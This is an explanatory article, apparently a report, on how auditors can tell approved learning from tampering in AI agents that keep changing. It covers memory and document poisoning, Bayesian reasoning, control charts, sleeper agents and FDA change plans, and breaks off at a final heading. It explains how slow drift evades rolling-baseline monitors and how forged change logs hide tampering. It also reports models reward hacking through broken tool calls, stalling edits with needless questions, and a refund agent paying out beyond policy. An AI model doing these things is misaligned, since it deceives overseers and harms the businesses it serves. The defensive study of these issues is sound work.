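# Telling expected change from tampering in AI systems that keep learning

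## What changes in a learning AI system, and what an auditor must decide

Some AI systems keep changing after release. Companies retrain models on how customers used them, vendors replace one version with the next, and agents (models that carry out tasks by calling other software) save notes in one session and read them in another. Operators want most of this change because it is how the system improves, but it also makes a common security check unreliable. With ordinary software, an inspector can compare the running program with the copy the developer released and treat any difference as suspicious. A system that learns will differ from last month's copy even if nobody has changed it improperly. An auditor, meaning anyone inside or outside the company whose job is to check the system, therefore has to find out whether a difference came from an approved upgrade, ordinary experience, a fault,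 or tampering, which is a deliberate change by someone without the authority to make it.

### The parts of a configuration

The auditor examines the system's configuration, which is everything that determines how it behaves at a given time. For an agent, this includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the persistent memory, the tools and skills, and the settings.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They change when a vendor ships a new version and when a company trains the model further on its own data. Either can happen often. Cursor, the maker of an AI coding assistant, reported in March 2026 that it retrains the assistant's model on live use and produces a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every five hours. At that pace, it would produce more than 400 intended checkpoints in 90 days. A company that rents its model usually doesn't hold the weights,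 and learns of an upgrade from a notice or a version number.

The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message) and settings such as which actions need a person's approval change when somebody edits them. These edits are short and easy to read, but they take effect at once, and each one reaches every agent that shares the file.

Persistent memory, the text or data that an agent carries from one session to later ones, grows through use. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked with two designs in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. SE-Agent condenses past attempts at programming tasks into general strategies and supplies them with the next task. AgentNet stores successful and failed attempts whole and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. An auditor can still trace a stored attempt back to the conversation behind it, but may not be able to do so for a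 strategy condensed from many attempts. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that poisoned memories become harder to deal with once agents summarise, merge and rewrite their memories on their own.

The set of tools and skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) changes mostly as agents add new ones. Some agents write a small program during one task and keep it for the next; others search public repositories and install what they find. A supplier can also update a tool without changing its name.

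Shao and colleagues put the whole process into one line of notation. They write the changeable parts of an agent as $\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$, for model, memory, tools and workflow, the last being the order in which the agent takes its steps or divides them among several agents. After task number $i$, an update rule $f$ takes the present parts, the record $\tau_i$ of what the agent did and the feedback $r_i$ that it received, and returns the new parts:

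$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

The formula has no separate term for the system prompt, which people usually edit by hand. It does show two ways to interfere. Someone can overwrite $\theta$ directly, or leave $f$ alone and supply it with chosen conversations and ratings. With the second method, every update the attacker causes is one the system was built to make.

### A refund agent after 90 days

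In an invented example, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent on a model rented from a vendor. The agent looks up orders, searches the retailer's policy documents and issues refunds, and after each conversation it saves a note of what it did and how the customer rated it. It grants 10 of every 100 refund requests in its first week and 30 of every 100 after 90 days. By then the vendor has upgraded the model, and the newer version may grant refunds more readily. The agent's memory has filled with notes of refunds that customers rated five stars, and the agent retrieves these notes whenever a new customer complains. The policy folder also holds a document, which nobody at the retailer remembers writing, that waives proof of a defect for purchases under 100 dollars.

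Any one of these could account for the whole rise, or several could combine. If the upgraded model follows retrieved documents more closely than the old one did, a document planted in the second week may have no effect until an upgrade in the sixth, and the timing would then suggest that the vendor caused the rise. The cause might also lie outside the configuration, since a bad batch of kettles would bring in more customers with valid claims.

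The memory explanation is more plausible than it may seem. Shao and colleagues use nearly the same case to illustrate misevolution, which is harmful change that a self-improving agent undergoes through its own learning, without an attacker. In their example, a service agent comes to associate refunds with good feedback and offers them to customers who have not asked. Future Humanism relates a real case, which it credits to IBM, in which a customer talked a service agent into an improper refund and then left a positive public review. The agent, which its owners had trained to value such reviews, began granting more refunds outside company policy. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* takes the same story from a report by Barbara Booth for CNBC. Both accounts are second-hand, so the case illustrates the pattern better than it shows how common it is.

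The customer's part in this makes it hard to separate learning from tampering. An ordinary customer might argue for a refund and then leave a grateful review. But someone who does the same from fifty accounts to teach the agent to pay out is poisoning it, which means tampering with it through the data, memories or feedback it learns from. The notes in the agent's memory could be the same in both cases, so the auditor needs to know who was behind the accounts to tell them apart.

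### Whether a change was authorised, and whether it is harmful

Whether a change was authorised and whether it does harm are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A change is authorised if someone approved it in advance or if it follows from recorded learning on authorised inputs. Authorised or not, a change may be harmful or harmless, and the refund agent can illustrate all four combinations.

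| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The vendor's upgrade, which the retailer accepted, makes replies faster and leaves refund decisions as they were. | Memories of well-rated refunds, saved just as the designers intended, lead the agent to pay customers who do not qualify. |
| Not authorised | A shop manager without editing rights corrects an out-of-date returns address in the system prompt. | An outsider plants a policy document that waives proof of a defect. |

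Cursor's retraining produced both kinds of authorised change at once. According to daily.dev, which summarises the company's account, the assistant's edits survived 2.28% more often after retraining, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. The same training also taught models to emit broken tool calls, which let them avoid a negative reward, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. No one had tampered with the system, so an auditor looking only for intruders would have missed both habits. An auditor who treated every harmful change as an attack would have mistaken the effects of Cursor's own training for tampering.

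The manager's correction, by contrast, helps customers, but it is still tampering in the sense used here because the manager made it deliberately and without authority. An auditor has reason to record it anyway, since someone with worse intentions could use the same route.

Faults are another cause of change, besides learning and tampering. For example, a deployment script might restore last year's system prompt, or a database error might save each five-star note ten times. A tool might start returning prices in dollars where the agent expects cents, so that every order looks small enough to refund without questions. Nobody approved or intended these changes. They share the bottom row of the table with the planted document, so an auditor who has shown only that a change lacked approval cannot yet call it tampering. Tampering requires a person who intended the change, and the configuration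 alone will rarely identify one.

### Integrity and the routes of tampering

Tampering destroys a system's integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise the system's outputs or behaviour. The term comes from information security, where integrity is one of three standard properties, along with confidentiality (keeping information secret) and availability (keeping the system running).

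The definition does not require harm to have occurred, only that the modification could compromise behaviour. Harm alone is not a breach either. If the refund agent went wrong through its own memories, its integrity is intact, however much money it has cost, because the learning was neither secret nor unauthorised. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about executives, who often have the power to override security controls and can explain unusual access as a business need. A change that a chief executive orders in private may satisfy every access rule and still breach integrity because it is secret. This seems to mean that, for an auditor, authority has to rest on a recorded procedure and not just on a person's rank.

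Banerjee and Aarne focus on the most advanced general-purpose models and expect most attacks to come through training data. They distinguish sabotage, which degrades what a model can do, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. Sabotage is harder to tell from a fault, since a botched upgrade also makes a model perform worse. They also describe an attack that needs no break-in, in which users coax undesirable answers out of a model and reward them with a thumbs-up, so that the developer's own retraining shifts the model's behaviour. They do not count financially motivated criminals among the main threats, because they think corrupting a model earns little compared with theft or ransomware. That judgement fits frontier model training better than it fits a refund agent, where an attacker who succeeds in changing the model can collect cash.

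For agents already at work, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is the more detailed guide. It is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps up to date; the release used here is from July 2026. Its entries match the parts of a configuration fairly closely. *Poison AI Model* covers tampering with weights, whether by altering them directly, fine-tuning the model further or training it on bad data. *Poison Training Data* covers that data and its labels. *Modify AI Agent Configuration* uses "configuration" more narrowly, for the files that set an agent up. An attacker with access to these files can rewrite the system prompt, replace knowledge sources, change tool settings or switch off human approval for risky actions. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers inserting hidden logic or a misleading description into harmless tools that an agent already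 uses.

Memory is a special case because users change it through ordinary conversation, for example by asking the assistant to remember a preference. MITRE's *Memory* explains that an attacker can use the same channel, either by talking to the system or by prompt injection, which is placing instructions in text that the model will later read. *Memory* is part of a broader MITRE entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which also covers instructions left in a long conversation thread.

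The planted refund policy falls under MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which describes documents placed where an agent's tools will find them. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* describes the same technique used against retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a store of documents and passes the results to the model. The attacker can word a document so that it always comes up for a particular query. An auditor who checked only the refund agent's weights, system prompt and saved notes would have missed the planted policy that led the agent to give away money.

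MITRE also grades each technique by how far it has moved beyond theory. It grades modified agent configuration and poisoned memory as "demonstrated", and the planted document one as "feasible", a lower grade. The grade for memory may already be out of date. In a February 2026 post quoted by Automation Switch, Microsoft counted 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies within 60 days to influence the memories of AI assistants for promotional purposes. The count does not show how many attempts succeeded. The catalogue also warns that attackers may delete or edit a user's chat history to hide a lasting change they have made to the model's behaviour. A clean history is therefore weak evidence against tampering unless someone has protected it from editing.

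An auditor can use the catalogue to decide where to look, but not to determine whether a change is tampering, because nearly every entry has an innocent counterpart. Employees edit configuration files, customers state preferences, and staff add policy documents every week. Baek and colleagues, who reviewed 66 studies of agent security in a September 2026 survey, list 13 open questions. One is how to distinguish legitimate learning from "adversarially induced belief drift" in an agent's memory. Another is how a monitor could separate a legitimate adaptation of an agent's goals from hostile drift without restricting the agent so much that it stops being useful. They acknowledge that their evidence has limits. They looked closely at 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or similar material, and found less on attacks that persist from one session to the next than on manipulated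 prompts. Work outside that selection may fill some of the gap.

The second half of the question about memory is how to roll back a compromised state without destroying what the agent has usefully learned. If the vendor still offers the old model, the retailer could restore the first week's configuration, which might well reduce refunds for a while. But this would also discard 90 days of notes on late deliveries, recurring defects and regular customers, and unless the restoration also covered the policy folder, the agent would soon find the planted document again. The right repair depends on the cause. If the cause is the vendor's upgrade, the retailer needs to run new tests and perhaps return to the earlier version. If it is the agent's memories of well-rated refunds, the retailer needs a measure of success other than customer ratings. If it is the planted document, the retailer has to remove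 it, find out who could write to the folder, and check every other agent that searches there.

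## What statistics can show when the system is meant to change

The retailer in the refund example might begin with an ordinary significance test. Suppose its staff sample 100 refund requests from the first week, of which the agent granted 10, and 100 from the ninetieth day, of which it granted 30. The null hypothesis is that the underlying rate did not change. If that were true, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 4 times in 10,000, so the staff can reject the null hypothesis with confidence. But they learn very little about tampering from this, because nobody expected the rate to stay the same. The vendor upgraded the model and the agent filled its memory, and either could have changed the rate without an intruder.

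More data does not fix this. With about 28,000 requests from each period, a rise from 10% to 10.5% would count as significant at the usual 5% level, and a system that learns will nearly always have changed that much on some measure. The same limit applies to tests that query a rented model to find out whether the vendor has replaced it.

### Three causes in one comparison

The auditor needs a test that compares the possible causes. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) notes that intrusion detection is strictly "not a binary but an n-valued problem", because one detector can respond to several kinds of intrusion. With a learning system, some of the possible causes are innocent. The simplest useful list has three causes: learning (which here includes every approved change), a fault, and tampering. Real cases can combine them,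 so the auditor has to define the categories so that they don't overlap. For instance, a case could count as tampering if anybody tampered, whatever else happened, and as a fault if there was a fault but no tampering. A change in the world, such as the bad batch of kettles, needs a fourth category unless the auditor can rule it out first.

Bayes' theorem then relates what the auditor believed before seeing some evidence $E$ to what the auditor should believe afterwards. For tampering ($T$) against learning ($L$):

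$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(L\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid L)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable tampering is than learning given the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often tampering would produce this evidence than learning would. The equation for a fault has the same form.

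If learning and tampering would each produce the refund agent's jump from 10 to 30 about equally often, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the jump barely changes the odds of tampering. The unexplained policy document is much better evidence. Its numbers in the table are invented but plausible.

| Cause | Probability before the document turns up | Chance of finding an unlogged document under this cause | Probability afterwards |
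|---|---|---|---|
| Learning or approved change alone | 90% | 2% | 59% |
| Fault, no tampering | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Tampering, whatever else happened | 1% | 80% | 26% |

The probability of tampering has risen from 1% to 26%, but learning is still more than twice as probable. This result depends heavily on the starting probabilities in the first column. A company can estimate how often learning and faults change its system from its change records and repair tickets, but it will have seen few or no proven cases of tampering, so the starting figure for tampering is a judgement. If the auditor had set that figure at 0.1%, the same document would have raised it only to about 3%. An honest audit report would give both results.

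The likelihood ratio is also hard to estimate, because legitimate and hostile changes come through the same channels. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) traces both gradual drift and attacker-induced drift to the same sources, including shifting inputs, feedback loops, search index updates and vendor changes.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, put a number on the difficulty for assistants that remember a user's preferences. When a new statement contradicts an old preference, the user may have changed their mind, or a retrieved document may have smuggled the statement in. Many systems decide by recency (how long ago something last confirmed the old preference) and provenance (which channel the new statement came through). Hossain and colleagues prove a limit for every rule that uses only those two features:

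$$\text{false acceptances}+\text{false rejections}\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The two terms on the left are the share of injected statements that the rule accepts and the share of genuine ones that it rejects. $\delta$ is the total variation distance between genuine and injected statements, which is the largest difference in how often the two kinds show any pattern of recency and channel. The attacker chooses statements that make $\delta$ as small as possible. If the imitation is perfect, $\delta$ is 0 and the rule does no better than random guessing. If $\delta$ is 0.3, a rule that accepts 20% of injected statements must reject at least 50% of genuine ones.

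A correct channel label may not help either. In one test case, an attacker plants a sentence in a document, and the user later pastes the passage containing it into the conversation. The sentence is then correctly labeled "user" even though the attacker wrote it.

They identify two ways to do better than judging by recency and channel. The first is to use the whole history of the interaction, which never hurts against a fixed attacker and usually helps, because recency and channel discard most of what the system has seen. The second is to ask the user, who can supply information the rule never had. They show that asking is worthwhile when the burden of interrupting the user, measured in errors, plus the error rate of the answers is lower than the error rate of the best rule that does not ask. If that rule is wrong 20% of the time, answers are wrong 5% of the time, and an interruption is as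 bad as a tenth of an error, then asking totals 15%, compared with 20% for the rule. For the retailer, the equivalent is to phone the policy team and ask whether anyone there wrote the document.

### The indistinguishability theorem

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their May 2026 paper on what they call the Misattribution Gap. In their example, an attacker uploads a document formatted as company policy to a memory store shared by a company's agents. The agents obey it and put customer numbers into board reports. The company blames the model and retrains it, but the numbers reappear in the reports because the document is still in the memory store.

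According to their theorem, any sequence of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory entry could also come from a misaligned agent (one whose own training has given it the bad behaviour) with a clean memory. They conclude that "model-layer auditing" cannot distinguish the two cases. By this term they mean red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), analysis of the model's internal activity, and behavioural retraining.

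In their proof, Ahad and colleagues start with the poisoned system and replace the poisoned entry with harmless filler. The filler's embedding, the list of numbers the store uses to find related text, has the same length as the original's, which is supposed to make the filler come up in the same searches. They then suppose that the agents are trained to reveal customer numbers as often as the poisoned agents did. Since the poisoned entry reads like ordinary policy and every safety classifier passed it, they argue that no field in the log distinguishes the two systems.

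There are several problems with this proof. By its own definition, a session log includes the text that each agent retrieved. One log therefore contains the poisoned policy and the other contains filler, and anyone who reads the logs or compares them with a list of approved documents will see the difference. The classifiers' failure to detect this difference doesn't show that the logs are indistinguishable. The swap may also fail, because similarity search depends on an embedding's direction as well as its length, so filler with an embedding of equal length may not be retrieved for the same queries. The claim that the systems "could produce an identical sequence" is also weak, because a language model that samples its words could produce almost any log on very rare occasions. For an auditor to be unable to tell the two systems apart, both would have to produce each log equally often, and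 matching the rate at which they leak customer numbers does not guarantee that the rest of the text matches.

The conclusion about auditing the model goes further than the proof, which deals only with logs. An auditor who tests the model with an empty memory instead of the shared one is running a new experiment. The model should still leak customer numbers if it is misaligned, and stop if it is sound. Ahad and colleagues' own comparison of the routes to misconduct lists misalignment, but not memory poisoning, as detectable by a model audit. If so, a clean audit after a confirmed leak is evidence for poisoned memory.

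A narrower version of the theorem holds. An auditor who sees only the agents' text and the classifiers' decisions, and never runs the model under other conditions, may be unable to tell a bad model from a bad memory. Many real investigations start with little more than that. The standard attribution methods that Ahad and colleagues tried did poorly on such cases, and one attributed every case to the model.

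The theorem does not apply to methods that inspect or change the memory store. Ahad and colleagues propose removing entries one at a time, starting with the most frequently retrieved, and re-running the agents until the harm stops. *DriftGuard* (2026) does something similar while an agent is working. In its example, an agent retrieves several memories, including a harmless one that looks suspicious and a normal-looking one that contains a malicious payment address. Only neutralising the malicious one changes what the agent does. This requires one full replay for each retrieved memory. Removing memories one at a time can fail if the attacker has planted two copies, because the agent still has the other copy, and *DriftGuard* cites attacks that assemble a harmful instruction from fragments that look innocent separately.

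Suppose the retailer removes the policy document, re-runs a sample of old requests, and sees refunds fall back to about 10 in 100. If tampering would lead to that result 90% of the time and the other two causes 10% of the time, the probability of tampering rises from 26% to 76%. The remaining 24% covers cases such as a synchronisation error that copied a withdrawn policy back into the folder. Removal shows which entry changed the agent's behaviour, but an honest note about a grateful customer can change it too, so the auditor still has to find out who put the entry there.

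### How often an alert is right

The prior odds matter even more when an automatic detector sorts the changes first. Suppose the retailer's system goes through 1,000 changes and one of them is tampering. The detector flags 90% of tampered changes (its sensitivity) and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. On average it will flag 0.9 tampered changes and about 50 legitimate ones (5% of 999), so about 1.8% of its alerts will be correct.

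Axelsson described this problem for ordinary computer networks in 1999. He imagined a small installation writing a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. He concluded that false alarms limit a detector far more than missed intrusions do, and he expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon ignore every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same arithmetic and proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal.

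The retailer approved or recorded most of its learning system's changes, so it can do more than wait. Suppose staff can use these records to explain 98% of the innocent changes but never the tampered one. If they set aside every explained change, about 20 innocent ones remain, and the detector will flag one of those on average. It will still produce an average of 0.9 true alerts, so an alert on an unexplained change is right about 47% of the time.

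The detector's alert multiplies the odds of tampering by 18 (90% divided by 5%), and a missing record multiplies them by 50 (100% divided by 2%), so a plain list of approved changes is more informative here than the detector. The calculation assumes that the detector gives false alarms on unexplained changes no more often than on explained ones. This may be optimistic, because faults also lack records and tend to look odd. If the detector flagged 20% of innocent unexplained changes, an alert on an unexplained change would be right about 18% of the time.

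All this depends on the tampered change having no record, but an insider who can write to the change log can forge one. If insiders forge a convincing entry half the time, an alert on an unexplained change is right about 31% of the time, and the retailer catches the tampering less than half the time. If they always forge one, every alert on an unexplained change is false. The tampered change is then among about 980 explained changes that the staff have agreed not to examine, so the records make the system less safe than it would be with the detector alone.

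In *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, Nagaraj (2026) treats the ability to rewrite the log as something an auditor has to check. He proposes a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains a digest of the one before it, so that an outside validator who holds the latest digest can detect any later edit. The chain doesn't protect against an entry that was false when an insider wrote it. To guard against false entries, someone other than the person making a change has to approve it, and the auditor should also sample some of the changes that have a logged explanation.

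### Five baselines

A statistical comparison also needs a baseline, the earlier state or range of states that the auditor compares with the present one. At least five baselines are available, and the choice often determines whether an alarm goes off.

| Baseline | What the auditor must have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original configuration | A saved copy or its recorded answers to fixed questions | Honest learning sets off alarms |
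| Last approved version | The same, plus a record of each approval | Small harmful shifts can pass one approval after another |
| Rolling average of recent behaviour | Regular measurements | A slow attacker moves the average |
| Peer copies with the same start | Several copies at work on comparable tasks | An attack that reaches every copy leaves no difference |
| Replay of the recorded learning | The starting state and a complete record of what followed | Poisoned records produce the same poisoned result again |

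Nagaraj uses the originally approved model as the baseline for monitoring. When the validators first approve a model, they record the probability it gives to each possible answer on a fixed set of inputs, and the firm and its validator both keep the set. He prefers comparing these probabilities to comparing weights because a large change in the weights can leave behaviour unchanged, while a small one can change it a great deal.

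After each update, he measures the divergence between the model's new answers and its previous ones and adds it to a running total. He warns that this total measures activity, not distance from the start. A model that takes 50 small steps away and 50 back has a large total but ends where it began. The total can also understate the distance, which is worse for security. For small steps, divergence grows with the square of the step's length, so after 100 equal steps in one direction, the model's divergence from the original is about 100 times the total. An attacker who pushes steadily in one direction can therefore move the model far while adding little to the total, and an auditor has to compare the present model directly with the first to see how far it has moved.

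The last approved version is the natural baseline for a company with a release process, because changes that somebody has already examined no longer count as deviations. But each approval changes the baseline. If reviewers accept any monthly change of up to one standard deviation (the typical day-to-day spread of the measurement), an attacker can move the system twelve standard deviations in a year and pass every review.

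Comparing an agent with its peer copies controls for shared influences, even ones that nobody can model. If the retailer runs twenty copies of the agent and assigns customers to them at random, the vendor's upgrade and the bad kettles affect all twenty alike, so a copy that grants three times as many refunds as the others needs another explanation. The number of copies limits how strong this evidence can be. If the staff suspect a particular copy in advance, it still has a one in twenty chance of being the most generous by luck alone. If they pick out the most generous copy afterwards, its rank alone is not evidence, because one copy always ranks first. The comparison would also miss the planted policy, since all the copies search the same folder. Because they were running an experiment, Ahad and colleagues could compare their poisoned agents with a twin system that accumulated only its own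 harmless outputs.

A replay is a more exact test than the other four. The auditor takes the original configuration, feeds in the recorded conversations, ratings and upgrades in order, and checks whether the update rule produces the system now in service. If it does not, something changed the system outside the recorded learning, the record is incomplete, or the updates involve randomness that nobody recorded. A replay can reveal that someone overwrote the configuration directly, but it cannot detect tampering that used the learning process as designed. If fifty false accounts rated refunds with five stars, those ratings are part of the record, and the replay reproduces their effect.

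### Slow drift and the CUSUM chart

Many changes are too small to notice on any one day. The usual tool for them is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced for industrial inspection in 1954. Let $z_t$ be the measurement on day $t$, such as the refund rate, expressed as the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the baseline. The chart keeps a running score:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

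The score starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is the daily excess the auditor tolerates. The score rises on days when the excess is above $k$ and falls towards zero on days when it is below, so even a small excess over $k$ will eventually cause an alarm if it persists.

If a system drifts upwards by 0.02 standard deviations a day, with no noise, its deviation from the fixed original baseline on day $t$ is $z_t = 0.02t$. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the score stays at zero for the first 25 days because $z_t$ does not exceed the allowance. The score rises by 0.02 on day 26, by another 0.04 on day 27, and so on. It reaches 4.62 on day 46 and 5.06 on day 47, when the alarm goes off.

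If the baseline is instead the mean of the previous 30 days, it lags behind the system, because the middle of that window is 15.5 days back. With a drift of 0.02 standard deviations a day, the gap grows during the first month to 15.5 times 0.02, or 0.31 standard deviations, and then stays there. Since 0.31 is less than the allowance, the score stays at zero, even though the system has moved 1.8 standard deviations by day 90 and more than 7 after a year. Any drift slower than about 0.032 standard deviations a day will also go undetected, and that can add up to nearly 12 standard deviations in a year.

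Noise would make the fixed-baseline alarm come earlier or later. It would also cause false alarms, but only about once every 930 days with these settings if the noise is independent and normally distributed.

The alarm on day 47 still does not identify who caused the drift, because honest learning at 0.02 a day would have set it off on the same date. An auditor who knows how fast honest learning should move the system can subtract that expected drift before applying the chart. Suppose peer copies drift by 0.02 a day and the suspect copy by 0.03. The excess is 0.01 a day, and the same chart applied to the excess gives an alarm on day 82. This later alarm reflects a difference that the copies' shared ordinary experience does not explain.

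### Control charts for agents that drift

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested fixed and rolling baselines on simulated agents that learn from one another. In the main experiment, five agents based on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini shared a pool of 50 questions. The answers to 40 of them never changed. The other 10 resembled questions about the weather or a share price, and their answers had a 4% chance of changing at each step. Each agent started with a different part of the answers in memory. At every step, it asked another agent five questions and saved what it learned.

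Agents that would not replace an answer they already had soon settled into a fixed state, and their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, which is chance level. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better on those questions, but their behaviour kept drifting.

To monitor the agents, Helm and colleagues reduced the whole group's answers to a single number at each step, so that similar states of the group got similar numbers. They drew a control chart, a graph with an upper and a lower limit set a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean of a reference period. With a fixed reference period (steps 100 to 300), the number for the honest agents soon drifted outside the limits and set off repeated false alarms. When the reference was instead a rolling window of the latest 200 steps, the limits moved with the agents and the number stayed mostly inside them.

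One of the five agents then became a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a set moment (here step 400) and afterwards answers with a planted phrase up to 75% of the time. When it reached that rate within 10 steps, the rolling chart gave several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the group's number drifted upwards and the limits drifted with it, so the number mostly stayed within them. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply after the sudden attack and then partly recovered, but after the slow attack it fell gradually and settled at a lower level. In 100 simulated repetitions with a simple retrieval rule in place of the language model, the slow attack was nearly indistinguishable from no attack on a chart with limits at five standard deviations.

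A slow attacker can therefore shift this baseline. Once a lasting shift is older than the window, every value in the window contains it and the chart returns to its ordinary false alarm rate, so a sudden attack has to escape notice for only 200 steps. A gradual attack can be harder still to detect, because spreading the same expected number of planted answers over more windows puts fewer in each. Helm and colleagues prove that the extra risk of an alarm can shrink towards zero while the total displacement remains. They add that CUSUM does not protect a rolling baseline if the attacker keeps each step below the allowance, as in the example with the 30-day mean.

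The proof requires enough sleeper agents, covers displacements only up to a ceiling, and assumes that the monitored number would vary randomly around a constant mean without an attack. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their own agents violate the last condition, but the simulations suggest that the weakness remains. In a network of 100,000 simulated agents with 999 contacts each on average, 100 sleepers got the planted phrase into the memories of 57% of the honest agents, and the chart gave fewer alarms than in matched runs without sleepers.

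Other runs were less favourable to the attacker. When the agents shared only 50 questions, a single sleeper reached every honest agent, but in networks of 1,000 or more the alarms became 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent. That increase is visible only in comparison with a matched run that has the same random events and no sleeper. A researcher can produce such a run, but the retailer cannot repeat the quarter with its customers and would have to approximate one with peer copies or a replay.

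Helm and colleagues derive a trade-off between learning and security from these results. A fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, a rolling one lets slow attackers through, and they conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems against every adversary. They also state that a fixed baseline detects hostile drift, but their proof does not establish this. An attacker who stays inside the fixed limits goes unnoticed, and if the system has already drifted outside them, an attack only adds to the many alarms already raised. The conjecture is plausible for monitors that see only questions and answers, which is the kind the experiments cover. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the conjecture extends to monitors that can also read memory writes and tool calls, though they expect it does.

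In practice an auditor can run both kinds of chart and treat every move of the baseline as a change to be checked. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for the behaviour of deployed agents, does something close to this. It compares prompts with a set of reference examples, which adapts as users mark alerts right or wrong. Before new examples take effect, the monitor runs its full drift test with both the original set and the proposed one. A slow attacker must therefore still get past a fixed reference, provided that the original set is sound. Helm and colleagues raise the same concern about their reference period, because an adversary already active during it helps define what later counts as normal.

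## Declaring permitted changes in advance

A list of approved changes is better evidence if someone wrote it before the changes took place and gave a copy to somebody else. Regulators of medical devices already work this way. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Manufacturers of AI devices, however, want to retrain them on new data. FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

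FDA introduced the predetermined change control plan in a 2019 discussion paper and developed it in a 2021 action plan. In 2022 Congress gave such plans a basis in law for all medical devices. FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can choose whether to have a plan.

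### The three parts and the two tests

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, describes the plan's three parts. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and states whether the manufacturer will make it manually or the device will make it automatically, and whether it will reach every device or only some.

For each change, the *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will handle the data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It includes the performance the new version must reach. FDA recommends a table that links every planned change to the methods that apply to it.

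In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It compares each modified version with the device as it was before any modification (the original-configuration baseline), so a manufacturer that follows the advice should notice when many small changes have added up to a large one.

Before releasing a change, the manufacturer checks whether the description of modifications specified it, and whether the change followed the protocol's methods and achieved the performance the protocol requires. If both conditions are met, the manufacturer documents the change in its own quality system and releases it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply. They usually require a new submission, because a plan should contain only changes that would have needed one anyway.

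The FDA illustrates the tests with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to speed up detection, as long as sensitivity (the share of real cases the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above a set level. A version that works 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy passes, but one for use with a new dose of the imaging drug fails because the plan doesn't cover dosing.

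Developers used the same process for a real update to *Fibresolve*, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that no subgroup of patients did worse than under the previous version.

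An auditor benefits mainly because the regulator holds a copy of the plan. FDA puts the plan's title and version number in the letter that authorises the device, so an insider can't quietly widen the limits later. The evidence for the second test is weaker because it stays in the manufacturer's own files, where an insider may still be able to invent a test result.

### Data that a release test lets through

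Neither test checks why someone made a change or who supplied the data behind it. If an attacker poisons the data for a planned retraining, the new version will pass both tests as long as it still meets its targets.

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen, although they were not studying attacks. They built software that applies preset release rules to successive versions of a medical model, and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original version had a sensitivity of 0.723. A new version went to clinicians for review if its sensitivity was more than 0.015 below that figure, and the software rejected any version below 0.65.

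In one round, the researchers contaminated the training data with records from another hospital. Sensitivity fell to 0.702 and the version went to review, as intended. In the next round, they added 100 records with grossly distorted measurements. The software approved the resulting version, although its sensitivity was even lower, at 0.697. The rules included a check on how far new data had drifted from the old, but it attached conditions only to scores between 0.30 and 0.70, and the distorted batch scored the maximum of 1.000.

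A separate alarm did go off, because the version already in service failed on the distorted records. The approval may have been reasonable, since 100 records among about 21,000 had little effect on the new model. But anyone who read only the release decision could not have known that the data were bad, and the decision would have been the same if an attacker had planted the distorted records. Afdideh and colleagues designed each of these rounds to produce a particular decision, so the results show how the rules work but don't measure how often bad data would pass in a hospital.

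### Few plans, and little continuous learning

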